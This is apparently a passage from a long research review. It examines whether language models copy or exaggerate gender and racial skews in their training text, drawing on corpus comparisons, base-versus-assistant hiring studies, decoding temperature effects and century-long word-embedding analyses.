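A model could therefore associate doulas with women even if "doula" and "she" never appear in the same sentence in its training text. This estimate is hard to extend to a real corpus because each neighbouring word has its own neighbours, and nobody knows in advance how much weight a model will give to each. The weights may also differ between models trained on the same text with different random seeds.

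Word embeddings partly solve this problem because they combine many indirect links into one score. Chen and colleagues checked their 124 subjects against GloVe, and its scores agreed with the stereotype for all of them. In the indirect prompts, the average shift across the four base models was in the predicted direction for 119 of the 124. The success rate would probably be lower for ordinary words, because the researchers chose subjects with well-known stereotypes. In the direct prompts, every base model shifted at least twice as far for subjects associated with women as for those associated with men.

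## Whether models copy the skew in their text or exaggerate it

A model can reproduce the direction of a stereotype in its corpus but exaggerate its size. If 80 percent of the engineers in a corpus are men and a model makes 95 percent of its engineers men, the corpus predicts the direction of the model's bias but not its size. To judge the size, researchers compare the model's share of men with the share in the corpus, the share in the workforce, or an equal split between men and women.

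### One occupation, three yardsticks

How biased a model appears can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared OLMo 7B, an early base model from the Allen Institute, with its training corpus, Dolma. For scientific occupations such as biologist and historian, women's share was about 26 percent in the corpus and 21 percent in the base model's output. It was about 78 percent in the output of OLMo 7B Instruct, the assistant made from the base model. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, puts women at 48 percent of American scientists. The base model's share is therefore about 5 percentage points below the corpus and 27 below the figure for American scientists, while the assistant's is about 52 points above the corpus and 30 above the figure for American scientists.

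| Yardstick | Women's share | Base model (21%) | Assistant (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 26% | −5 | +52 |
| Workforce | 48% | −27 | +30 |
| Equal shares | 50% | −29 | +28 |

The base model reproduces the skew in the corpus almost accurately, but it greatly exaggerates the shortage of women in the workforce. The base model and the assistant are about equally biased when compared with equal shares of men and women, but in opposite directions.

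Only a comparison with the corpus tests whether a model copies its text. The share of women is 22 points lower in the corpus than in the workforce, and another 5 points lower in the model. Most of what looks like exaggeration when the model is compared with the workforce was therefore already in the text.

### OLMo 7B and its corpus

Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations. In sentences that mentioned the occupation, they counted occurrences of 15 female words, such as "she" and "aunt", and 15 male words. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent.

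The researchers wrote 23 prompts for each occupation: 13 neutral ones, five about a capable worker and five about a poor one. They gave the base model openings to continue, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and asked the tuned models to describe a person. The three models produced more than 3 million texts, with 50 responses to each prompt under four settings for choosing words. The researchers counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if all were male, and discarded the rest.

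They then subtracted women's share in the corpus from women's share in the output and averaged the differences over the occupations. They call a positive result "amplification", but it means only that women's share was higher in the output than in the corpus, which could weaken or strengthen a stereotype. The average was −8.5 points for the base model, +10.5 for a version trained on example answers, and +27.1 for OLMo 7B Instruct, which was also trained on preferences between answers. The table gives the results for some groups of occupations, with approximate corpus shares.

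| Occupations | Women in corpus | Change in base model | Change in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 58% | −5.6 | +18.2 |
| Cleaning | 52% | +2.7 | +29.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | −12.6 | +37.0 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 29% | −15.7 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14.1 | +7.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7.1 | +50.9 |
| Construction | 13% | −7.3 | +10.0 |

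Women made up a smaller share of the people in the base model's text than in the corpus in 21 of 22 groups, including personal care, where the corpus leaned female. The gap between the most female and most male groups hardly changed, from 45 percentage points in the corpus to about 49 in the base model's text. This looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each stereotype, and it resembles the broad masculine preference that Conti and colleagues found in translation systems.

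Instruct wrote about far more women than its base model did. The number rose in every group, but the increase was smallest in repair and construction. In Instruct's text, women's share ranged from about 23 percent in construction to more than 80 percent in healthcare support, a gap of around 60 points. By that measure, Instruct separated men's and women's work more sharply than the base model did. The two models were given different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

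Discarding texts that mention both men and women could account for some of the base model's apparent exaggeration. Suppose every text mentions two people, and each is a man 75 percent of the time, independently of the other. Two men appear in 56.25 percent of texts and two women in 6.25 percent. After the mixed texts are discarded, 90 percent of the remaining texts are about men, although only 75 percent of the model's characters were men. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many short texts mention only one person, but it would still make the skew look larger.

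A newer base model from the same developer behaved differently. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. In nearly all of the 84 occupations, the base model's stories had a higher share of women than American labour statistics do. The prompt introduced a personal narrative that would fill in missing details such as name and gender, so it was more like a request to an assistant than the openings used for OLMo 7B were. The researchers did not count occupations in the pretraining corpus, so their result cannot show whether the base model copied the skew in its training text.

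Gadhia and colleagues did examine the text used in the next stage of training, on example answers. It had 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations they studied in detail appeared more often with men. After that stage, the odds that a character would be a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model. The ratio was 2.77 after training on preferences and 3.14 after training on tasks with checkable answers. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 30 percent share of women to 57 percent. The rise above the base model is clear, but the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap too heavily to rank them. The researchers conclude that neither the overall count of gendered words nor the count by occupation explains the increase.

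### GPT-2 and the American workforce

Before corpora like Dolma were available, researchers often had to compare models with the workforce instead. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues collected 396,000 completions from the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The prompts had the form "The woman works as a", sometimes with a word for the person's ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics, or with a first name in place of "the woman". The researchers matched 44 of the 50 most common jobs to American labour statistics for 2019 and adjusted for having prompted the model equally often for each group.

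GPT-2 understated how segregated male-dominated and female-dominated jobs are. It overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they held less than 25 percent of positions, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they held more than 75 percent. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses and female plumbers, than about workers who fit expectations.

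Yet GPT-2 concentrated women in a few jobs. The five most common made up 41 percent of its answers for women, compared with 17 percent for the five most common jobs among real American women. It described 14 percent of women as waitresses and 11 percent as nurses, although only about 4 percent of American women are nurses. Eight jobs accounted for half of its answers for women, compared with 16 for men.

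These results are compatible because the gender split within a job depends on the ratio between the rates at which women and men hold it. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 4 percent of women and 0.4 percent of men are nurses. Women then make up 91 percent of nurses. If a model raises the rates to 11 and 1.1 percent, it produces nearly three times as many nurses of each gender, but women still make up 91 percent of them. Whether GPT-2 exaggerated the skew therefore depends on whether one measures the gender split within each job or how women are distributed across jobs.

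Kirk and colleagues did not count jobs in GPT-2's training text, so their study cannot show how much of the skew came from the text and how much the model added. They also kept the software's default limit on how many of the most likely words the model could draw from, which may have added to the crowding into a few jobs by excluding rarer ones.

Later models often depict a larger share of women than the workforce has, as in the story openings that Chen and colleagues collected. All ten assistants also wrote about fewer men than human ratings of stereotypes would imply. Women made up at least 80 percent of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did so in only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined the people that four models invented for 41 occupations. Women were modestly overrepresented on average, but men were overrepresented among truck drivers, construction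 workers and electricians.

The result for race also depends on the baseline. In the same study, the share of White workers was about 31 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, and that of Black workers was 9 points below. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above, and that of Asian workers 12 points above. White people were still the majority in most occupations, so they were underrepresented compared with the workforce but overrepresented compared with equal shares.

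### Larger models

If larger models simply predicted text better, they should match its skew more closely. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, tested this on RoBERTa and T5, which learn to fill in missing words. They removed the pronoun from sentences such as "he worked as an engineer" and measured how much the job raised the probability of the stereotypical pronoun. The average effect was larger in the bigger models of both families.

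On Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, the larger models made fewer errors, but a greater proportion of those errors followed a stereotype. The proportion was 17 percent for the smallest version of DeBERTa, a related model, and 41 percent for the largest. The number of stereotyped errors can fall even as their proportion rises. For example, a model with 12 stereotyped errors out of 30 makes fewer of them than a model with 17 out of 100.

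Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, provide broader evidence, from 24 models and 30 European languages. They compared masculine and feminine versions of sentences linked to 16 stereotypes, such as "I am emotional" followed by "he said" or "she said". For each group of sentences they calculated q, the average relative likelihood of the masculine version, and then divided:

stereotype rate = q for male stereotypes / q for female stereotypes.

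A rate of 1 means no overall stereotyping. If a model's q were 0.60 for sentences about leadership and similar traits, and 0.50 for those about beauty and similar traits, its rate would be 1.2. Dividing the two prevents a general preference for masculine forms from counting as a stereotype by itself. The rate rose with model size in every family that Rowe and colleagues could compare, in both base and tuned models. It was also generally higher in languages that a model officially supported, which suggests that models express stereotypes more strongly in languages they handle well.

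These results show stronger stereotyping, but not necessarily exaggeration, because neither study compared the models with the text they learned from. Suppose that text uses "he" for 80 percent of engineers, a small model gives "he" a probability of 65 percent, and a larger model gives it 78 percent. The larger model is more stereotyped, but it also copies the text more accurately.

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, give reasons why scale could either increase or reduce bias. Larger models fit their text better, including its stereotypes. But they also rely less on crude shortcuts, which may include stereotypes, and they make fewer of the errors that many fairness tests count.

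The effect of model size may also depend on the training text. Ali and colleagues trained four sizes of BERT, another model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia, on web pages from Common Crawl, and on both. As size increased, the gap between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations grew slightly on Wikipedia, shrank on Common Crawl and showed no consistent trend on the mixture. A larger model therefore need not be more stereotyped, but their largest had only 110 million parameters and trained for 8,000 steps, so the pattern may not hold for modern models.

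### Exaggeration without error

A model can estimate every probability correctly and still produce text that exaggerates the skew in its corpus. Suppose it gives "he" a probability of 80 percent and "she" 20 percent, matching its corpus. If the software that generates the text picks a word at random according to these probabilities, about 80 percent of the texts will have "he", but if it always picks the most likely word, all of them will.

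Many systems use a setting between these extremes, called temperature. Lower temperatures favour likely words more. With only two options, one of which has probability p, the share of texts containing that option at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

For p = 0.8, this gives:

| Temperature | Texts with "he" |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |

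The effect strengthens whichever option is more common, so it would favour women where "she" is more likely. In the OLMo 3 study, which used these four temperatures, lower temperatures produced more female characters. Thaler and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 for OLMo 7B and found that their settings made little practical difference. All of those settings left some chance of choosing a word other than the most likely one.

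Machine translation shows the effect clearly. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which develops several possible sentences at once and keeps the likeliest. In translations from German to English, sampling correctly included 35 percent of the cases of "she", while beam search included only 4 percent. The researchers had trained the beam-search model for much less time to equalise translation quality, which may explain part of that difference. But beam search also favoured the more common gender in fully trained models. In translations into German, it favoured the feminine "sie", which is especially common because it can also mean "they" or "you".

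The effect does not appear in every test. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) compared search and sampling in GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet and found that the two gave similar results on measures based on ratios between groups.

Exaggerated output can also become training text for later models. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that when models learned from model-written text, beam search amplified biases more than sampling did. In one experiment, 23 percent of the original data was toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first model's output, and the share then fell further. Mentions of female engineers could become rarer in the same way if they were already a minority in the text, but the experiments on generated text measured toxicity and repetition, not gender.

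## Whether favouring women and Black candidates begins in pretraining

In two large studies that compared recent base models with the assistants made from them, the base models on average chose women slightly more often than equally qualified men and showed no large or consistent preference by race. The forecast that a model's choices will favour men and White people therefore fails for these base models as well as for assistants. The studies disagree about how much of the assistants' preference for women comes from post-training.

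### What a matched pair can show

A matched pair is a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. Researchers give both the same applications and subtract the base model's preference from the assistant's. Architecture and pretraining corpus cannot explain the difference, because both models share them.

The difference between base and post-trained models reflects post-training as a whole. Researchers need the versions in between to find out which stage was responsible, but few developers publish them. Part of the difference may also arise because post-trained models answer less randomly. Random answers make a base model's preference look weaker than it is, so the measured preference can grow while the underlying one stays the same.

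### Ten pairs and 177 occupations

Wang and colleagues tested 20 assistants and nine base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates from public data on skills, education and experience. Each candidate's résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block of text near the top stated these attributes. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two different candidates by answering "1" or "2".

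The researchers estimated the effect of each attribute with this regression:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = sum of β × (difference between i and j in each attribute).

The attributes include gender, race, disability, qualifications and position in the prompt. For gender, β is the logarithm of the discrimination ratio between a woman and a man who are otherwise identical. The table gives results for the ten matched pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Two of the assistants share a base model.

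| Candidate | Base models | Added by post-training | Assistants | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.101 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.077 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.053 | −0.087 | 152% |

The growth figures are large mainly because the base effects are tiny. Dividing the added effect by the growth, using unrounded values, gives 0.101 / 3.96 = 0.0255 for women and 0.077 / 4.13 = 0.0187 for Black candidates. These results match the base effects in the paper's tables. Base models therefore chose women 2.6 percent more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 1.9 percent more often than equally qualified White ones. In 1,000 choices between an equally qualified man and woman, a base model would pick about 506 women, and an assistant about 532.

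Both base effects are statistically significant, but the one for race is less secure. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two machine-learning methods that do not assume the effects simply add up. The preference for women was 1.9 or 3.2 percent, depending on the method. The preference for Black candidates was 0.4 or 1.0 percent, and neither figure was statistically significant.

### How human employers compare

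The table compares the ten pairs with the study's main human benchmark, the review of 169 experiments with employers in several countries from 2005 to 2020. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Employers | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | +4% (1 to 7) | +2.6% | +13% |
| Black relative to White | −32% (−36 to −27) | +1.9% | +10% |

Two American benchmarks show smaller racial gaps. In a review of 24 field experiments, White applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, so Black applicants received about 26 percent fewer. In the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters with large companies, the gap was about 9 percent. Base models favour Black applicants, which is the opposite direction from all three benchmarks.

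Base models and human employers both slightly favour women. The models probably did not learn this from records of real hiring decisions, because a model that had would also favour White candidates, if only weakly.

### Weak preferences or weak answers

The base models answered almost at random. Candidates' attributes explained practically none of the variation in their choices (a pseudo-R² of about 0, compared with 0.29 for the assistants). The base models still slightly preferred candidates with better grades, more experience and stronger skills. Post-training multiplied the weight of each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5, and the effects of gender and race by about 5.

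These numbers are similar enough to suggest that much of the growth comes from the assistants responding to the candidates more often instead of picking at random. If a base model responded to the candidates in only a quarter of its decisions and otherwise picked at random, every effect would grow roughly fourfold once it always responded. Expressing each preference in months of work experience is one way to allow for this. Being a woman counted as much as 3.3 months of experience in the base models and 3.8 months in the assistants. Being Black counted as much as 2.4 months in the base models and 2.9 in the assistants, while the disability penalty shrank from 4.4 months to 2.6. Measured against grades or technical skills, the preferences for women and Black candidates rose more, by 40 to 55 percent.

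The results by occupation show that better answering is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' regression lets the preference for women vary with women's share of each occupation. For occupations with average pay and employment, it gives the following preferences.

| Occupations | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Most male-dominated | −0.2% | +11.5% |
| Most female-dominated | +5.3% | +15.7% |

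In the most male-dominated occupations, base models had almost no gender preference, but the assistants favoured women by 11.5 percent. Post-training therefore added a preference for women, since only reducing the random answers would have left the assistants with almost no preference in these occupations. The added preference was about the same size in men's and women's jobs. Post-training also made the preference stronger in better-paid occupations, a pattern that base models did not show. The same check is inconclusive for race, because neither the base models' preference nor the change after post-training varied reliably with Black workers' share of an occupation.

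The added preference depends on what the résumé includes. When a résumé listed no work experience, the assistants' preference for women fell from about 16 percent to 8 percent, and their preference for Black candidates fell from about 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Base models showed no such drop. Wang and colleagues compare the assistants' behaviour with that of human evaluators, who often expect less of candidates from marginalised groups when information is missing.

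### Ten pairs with names instead of labels

The preference that post-training adds is smaller when only a name indicates a candidate's gender and race. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models released in 2025 or later, each from a different developer. They wrote ten vacancies for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, with two candidates per vacancy. They changed one candidate's name and graduation year to indicate gender, race and age. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten times with each candidate first. Software restricted the answer to the two candidates' names, so even the base models almost always gave a usable answer.

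On average, the base models chose women 2.0 percentage points more often than men, Black candidates 0.3 points less often than White ones, and older candidates 2.1 points less often than younger ones. Post-training shifted the models' choices 1.1 points towards women, 1.5 points towards Black candidates and 3.6 points away from older candidates.

Between two evenly matched candidates, a change of one percentage point changes the odds by about 4 percent. The assistants' total preference for women, 3.1 points, therefore corresponds to a change of roughly 13 percent in the odds, the same as in the study with explicit labels. But the base models already had about two thirds of that preference here, compared with a fifth in the study with explicit labels.

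The table gives the results for each model in percentage points. The second column shows how strongly the base model responded to the match between a candidate's skills and the vacancy.

| Model | Response to skills, base | Women, base | Women, assistant | Black, base | Black, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | +6 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
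| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | +3 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | +1 | +4 | −7 | 0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | +3 | +10 | +1 | 0 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 0 | +4 | −6 | +1 |

Seven of the ten base models significantly favoured women and none favoured men. Five significantly favoured Black candidates, three favoured White candidates and two showed no clear racial preference.

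A few models account for most of the average change. Without Gemma and Granite, the shift towards Black candidates almost disappears. Without Nemotron, the shift towards women falls from 1.1 to 0.5 points but remains significant.

The models with the largest changes all had base versions that hardly responded to candidates' skills. Among the five base models that responded most, the average preference was 2.4 points for women and 1.6 for Black candidates. After post-training, these averages fell slightly, to 1.8 and 0.8, so the entire average increase came from the other five models. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are just ten models and the figures are rounded. It supports the idea that post-training increases a measured preference partly by teaching the model to do the task.

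Gemma and Granite are harder to explain this way, because their base versions clearly favoured White names and random answers cannot create a preference. They are the closest controlled match to the forum commenter's report that OpenAI's davinci-002 always picked the White-sounding résumé. The test format may have contributed, because each model had to answer with a candidate's name and base models may give rare names a lower probability whatever the candidate's merits. Base Granite chose Black women, whose names in the study included Lakesha and Tomeka, 12 points less often than White women. The gap between Black and White men was only 2 points and not significant. Bone and colleagues did not test the rare-name explanation.

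Bone and colleagues tested Olmo 3, whose developer publishes a version from each stage of post-training. The preference for women was 2.6 points in the base model, 2.6 after training on example answers, 2.3 after training on preferences between answers, and 2.4 in the final model. The preference for Black candidates fell from 2.0 points in the base model to about zero after training on example answers.

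Wang and colleagues found the opposite tendency inside a model of the same family and size. After post-training, stating that a candidate was a woman or Black pushed the model's internal activity further towards choosing that candidate. They point to the safety examples in Olmo's post-training data, which include text advocating equal treatment by gender and race, but less about disability. The findings may conflict because an explicit statement of race resembles those examples more than a name does.

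The largest and most consistent effect in the study with names was on age. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, and Granite went from no age preference to a penalty of 10 points. In Olmo, training on example answers raised the penalty from 5 points to 10. These results are a problem for the theory that developers overcorrected for discrimination, because American law also protects workers over 40. Post-training may have taught models about some kinds of discrimination more thoroughly than others.

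### Why stereotypes survive the shift

Post-training can make a model favour women more while leaving its stereotypes almost unchanged, because the odds that a model will choose or write about a woman have two parts:

log odds of a woman = general lean + effect of the occupation.

Stereotypes lie in the second part, and post-training can raise the first without changing it.

Gadhia and colleagues found this pattern in stories by OLMo 3 7B. The odds that a character was female were about 8 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If a base model made 2 percent of its carpenters and 80 percent of its nurses women, the 3.1-fold increase in the odds after post-training would raise those shares to about 6 and 93 percent. They assumed in their regression that post-training changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so the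 regression alone cannot prove that the stereotypes persisted. But when they looked at each occupation separately, the male-dominated ones were still the least likely to have female characters.

Fuentes and Mueller compared their internal measure of a user's competence in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the demographic groups largely unchanged. That order did not always match traditional stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored Black and Hispanic women higher than White men.

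Their hiring test found no significant differences between groups, but it was too small to contradict the matched-pair studies. With 111 résumés, each group's hiring rate had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, which is too wide to detect a preference of 2 or 3 points.

OpenAI researchers reported a much larger change in a different kind of bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name in a stereotyped way. Across four models, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final version than before reinforcement learning, the last part of post-training. For example, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user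 named Anthony. The final model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

This result could occur even if the models' associations did not change. A model that answers correctly has less opportunity to express a stereotype, even if it still links women with infants. The comparison also began with models that had already learned from example answers, so it does not measure the change from a base model. It examined how models treat users, which can differ from how they treat job candidates.

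Different tests of the same kind of model can also show racial bias in different directions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of human annotators. All the base models agreed more closely with White annotators than with Black ones, by an average of 0.089 on the study's scale. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Base models can reflect White people's judgements more closely without consistently preferring White candidates.

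### Where the lean in base models could come from

Random answering explains why the preferences of many base models look small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama base models without worked examples were right 48 percent of the time on a mathematics task and 50 percent on a task that involved choosing the better answer, which is close to guessing. But guessing does not explain why seven of ten base models leaned towards women and none towards men.

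Stereotypes in the corpus explain part of the pattern. In the study with explicit labels, base models favoured women most in female-dominated jobs, as they would if they matched candidates to the usual gender of the occupation. But matching alone should produce an equally strong preference for men in male-dominated jobs, and the base models were neutral in those jobs. Something else must have added a small general preference for women.

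One possible source of the preference is recent writing on the web, which includes many company statements about diversity and many articles about recruiting women. A model could learn from these which hiring choice usually follows. The résumés in that study may have strengthened the effect, because a block stating a candidate's gender, race and disability resembles a modern equal-opportunity form. No direct evidence links such text to the preference, since neither study searched a pretraining corpus for hiring decisions. The explanation is weaker for race, because if shared web text taught base models to favour Black candidates, the direction of the bias should be more consistent across models from ten developers than it is.

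Another possibility is that base models learned the preference from the output of earlier assistants, since AI text is now common online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. After correcting for errors in the detection software, it estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from close to zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which implies a share of about 11 percent in early 2025.

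The share of AI text in a model's corpus could be much lower. Developers include pages from before chatbots existed and filter out pages they consider poor. AI text was also least common on the best-connected sites, at 11.6 percent, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected. Visokay and colleagues did not examine how AI text affects the models trained on it.

Some developers also add text that resembles post-training data. Olmo 3's midtraining deliberately includes instructions, and Lambert describes evidence that the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 were trained on material very similar to standard test questions. Some of these models improved on mathematics tests even when researchers rewarded their answers at random, which should happen only if they had already seen similar problems. This evidence is limited to mathematics and doesn't show that pretraining included assistants'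 views about hiring.

If assistant-like text caused the preference, base models trained on more of it should favour women more. The available comparison gives little support for this. In the study with names, Olmo 3 favoured women by 3 points, but Qwen 3.5 had no gender preference and slightly favoured White candidates. Two models are far too few to settle the question, and nobody outside Alibaba, Qwen's developer, knows how much assistant-like text Qwen 3.5 was trained on.

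It is also unclear how an assistant would have acquired the preference. Training on human preferences is an obvious source, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models trained on partly overlapping preference data differed in which gender they favoured. They concluded that this depended largely on the individual training run. Base models and assistants both tend to favour women and younger candidates, but they would share this tendency whether base models learned it from text written by assistants or assistants inherited it from their base models.

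Testing a base model whose corpus ended before 2022 on the same résumés could help show whether chatbot text causes the preference for women. If the model favoured women, chatbot text could not be the cause. If it favoured men, newer models' preference for women could come from either chatbot text or changes in what people have written since then. To find out which, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the chatbot text removed from its corpus.

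## What older text says and how much of it models read

Ending a corpus before 2022 would exclude most chatbot text, but the rest would still be mostly recent. The forecast about older text usually concerns much larger differences in age, such as that between Victorian novels and present-day web pages. It depends on how people wrote about gender and race in earlier periods, and on how much of that writing models are trained on. Older books separate men from women more sharply than recent ones do, but some old associations are the reverse of today's, and ordinary corpora contain little old text.

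### Jobs in a century of American text

Researchers can measure past associations by computing a separate set of word embeddings from the text of each decade. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared nine such sets, covering the 1910s to the 1990s. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For each decade they averaged the embeddings of 20 words for men, such as "he" and "uncle", and of 20 words for women. They then measured how far each occupation lay from the two averages:

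bias = distance from the men's average − distance from the women's average.

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women than to the words for men. In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women in the census tended to have higher scores. The average score was negative throughout the century, but from the 1950s it moved steadily towards zero as women's share of these occupations grew.

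A given score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. One straight line fitted to all nine decades explained 24 percent of the variation, and adjusting for each decade separately raised that only to 30 percent. If anything, the scores matched the census more closely in older text. An earlier version of the study, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), reports that the relationship explained 27 to 30 percent of the variation for the 1910s to the 1930s, and 11 to 18 percent for the 1970s to the 1990s.

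These results favour the simplest forecast, that a model trained on text from the 1920s should associate jobs in general with men more strongly than one trained on text from the 1990s. Old census tables would predict the skew of individual jobs much less well, because about 70 percent or more of the variation comes from something else.

Stereotype accounts for part of the remainder. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men. Garg and colleagues compared embeddings of recent news articles with crowdworkers' ratings of how male or female each occupation seemed. The ratings explained 66 percent of the variation in the embedding scores, compared with 45 percent for women's actual share of the jobs. When an occupation looked more female in the news text than the workforce figures suggested, the crowdworkers usually rated it that way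 too (correlation 0.81). The same check is impossible for the oldest text because nobody collected such ratings in 1910.

### Changing descriptions of women and Asian people

Garg and colleagues scored adjectives in the same way. To study ethnic groups, they replaced the words for men and women with lists of common surnames. The table gives the three adjectives closest to women compared with men, and the three closest to Asian surnames compared with White ones.

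| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate | irresponsible, envious, barbaric |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming | disorganized, outrageous, pompous |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial | inhibited, passive, dissolute |

Single entries in such lists are noisy, as "morbid" suggests, and the researchers advise against reading much into them. The overall pattern is more reliable. Scores for the full set of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement, than between any other two consecutive decades. Words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", were strongly associated with men, but this bias slowly weakened after 1960. At that rate, the words would have become equally associated with men and women shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no clear trend over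 the same period.

"Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in the 1920s but had dropped out of the top hundred by the 1990s, while "emotional" had become much more associated with women. A model trained on text from the 1920s could therefore associate women strongly with "hysterical", which a modern test would not measure, and only weakly with "emotional", which it would.

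The change for Asian surnames was larger. Before 1950 the closest adjectives included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and by the 1980s words such as "passive" and "sensitive" had largely replaced them. Garg and colleagues checked this against surveys in which Princeton students chose traits for Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969. For traits in both the first and last surveys, changes in the students' answers explained 47 percent of the variation in how the embeddings changed. The students' answers at any one time explained only 15 percent of the variation in the embedding scores. The method could not cover Black Americans because they share too many surnames with White Americans.

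### Two centuries of English books

In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) went back to 1800 and used group labels instead of surnames, which let them include Black people. Their embeddings came from 850 billion words of English-language books. For each of 14 social groups, they averaged the cosine similarity between a trait and all the group's labels, then subtracted the same average for a comparison group. They treated the traits with the largest differences as the group's most distinctive.

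Those traits changed quickly. On average, only 34 percent of a group's ten most distinctive traits in one decade were still among its top ten in the next. Their tone changed much less. On a scale from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), trait ratings showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. The traits associated with fat, young, Asian and Native American people became less positive, and those associated with poor people became less negative.

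The table covers the groups defined by gender and most of those defined by race. The second column gives the correlation between a group's associations with about 400 traits in the first decade of the nineteenth century and its associations with them in the last decade of the twentieth. A correlation of 1 would mean the pattern had stayed the same.

| Group | Correlation, first and last decades | Average tone of top traits | Trend in tone |
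|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.73 | +1.15 | none |
| Men | 0.58 | +1.75 | none |
| Black | 0.46 | −1.18 | none |
| White | 0.41 | +0.65 | none |
| Asian | 0.41 | +0.08 | less positive |
| Hispanic | 0.31 | −0.63 | none |
| Native American | 0.26 | +0.30 | less positive |

Judging from these figures, a model trained on old books should reproduce more of today's gender stereotypes than racial ones. It could portray Black people negatively without linking them to the particular traits in a modern test. From 1800 to 1809, the traits most distinctively associated with Black people in text included "helpless", "rebellious" and "deceitful", and in the 1990s they included "grouchy", "greedy" and "egotistical".

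The high correlation for women, however, overstates how stable gender stereotypes were. Many traits appear with both men and women, so the two groups have similar patterns of association. The correlation between these patterns rose from 0.74 in the earliest decade to 0.94 by the 1990s. Much of the stability over time may therefore come from associations that women share with men. The rise also indicates that older books distinguished more sharply between the sexes, which must be true for the forecast of a stronger bias to hold. The evidence for growing similarity between groups was less consistent when Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller American corpus with a better balance of genres.

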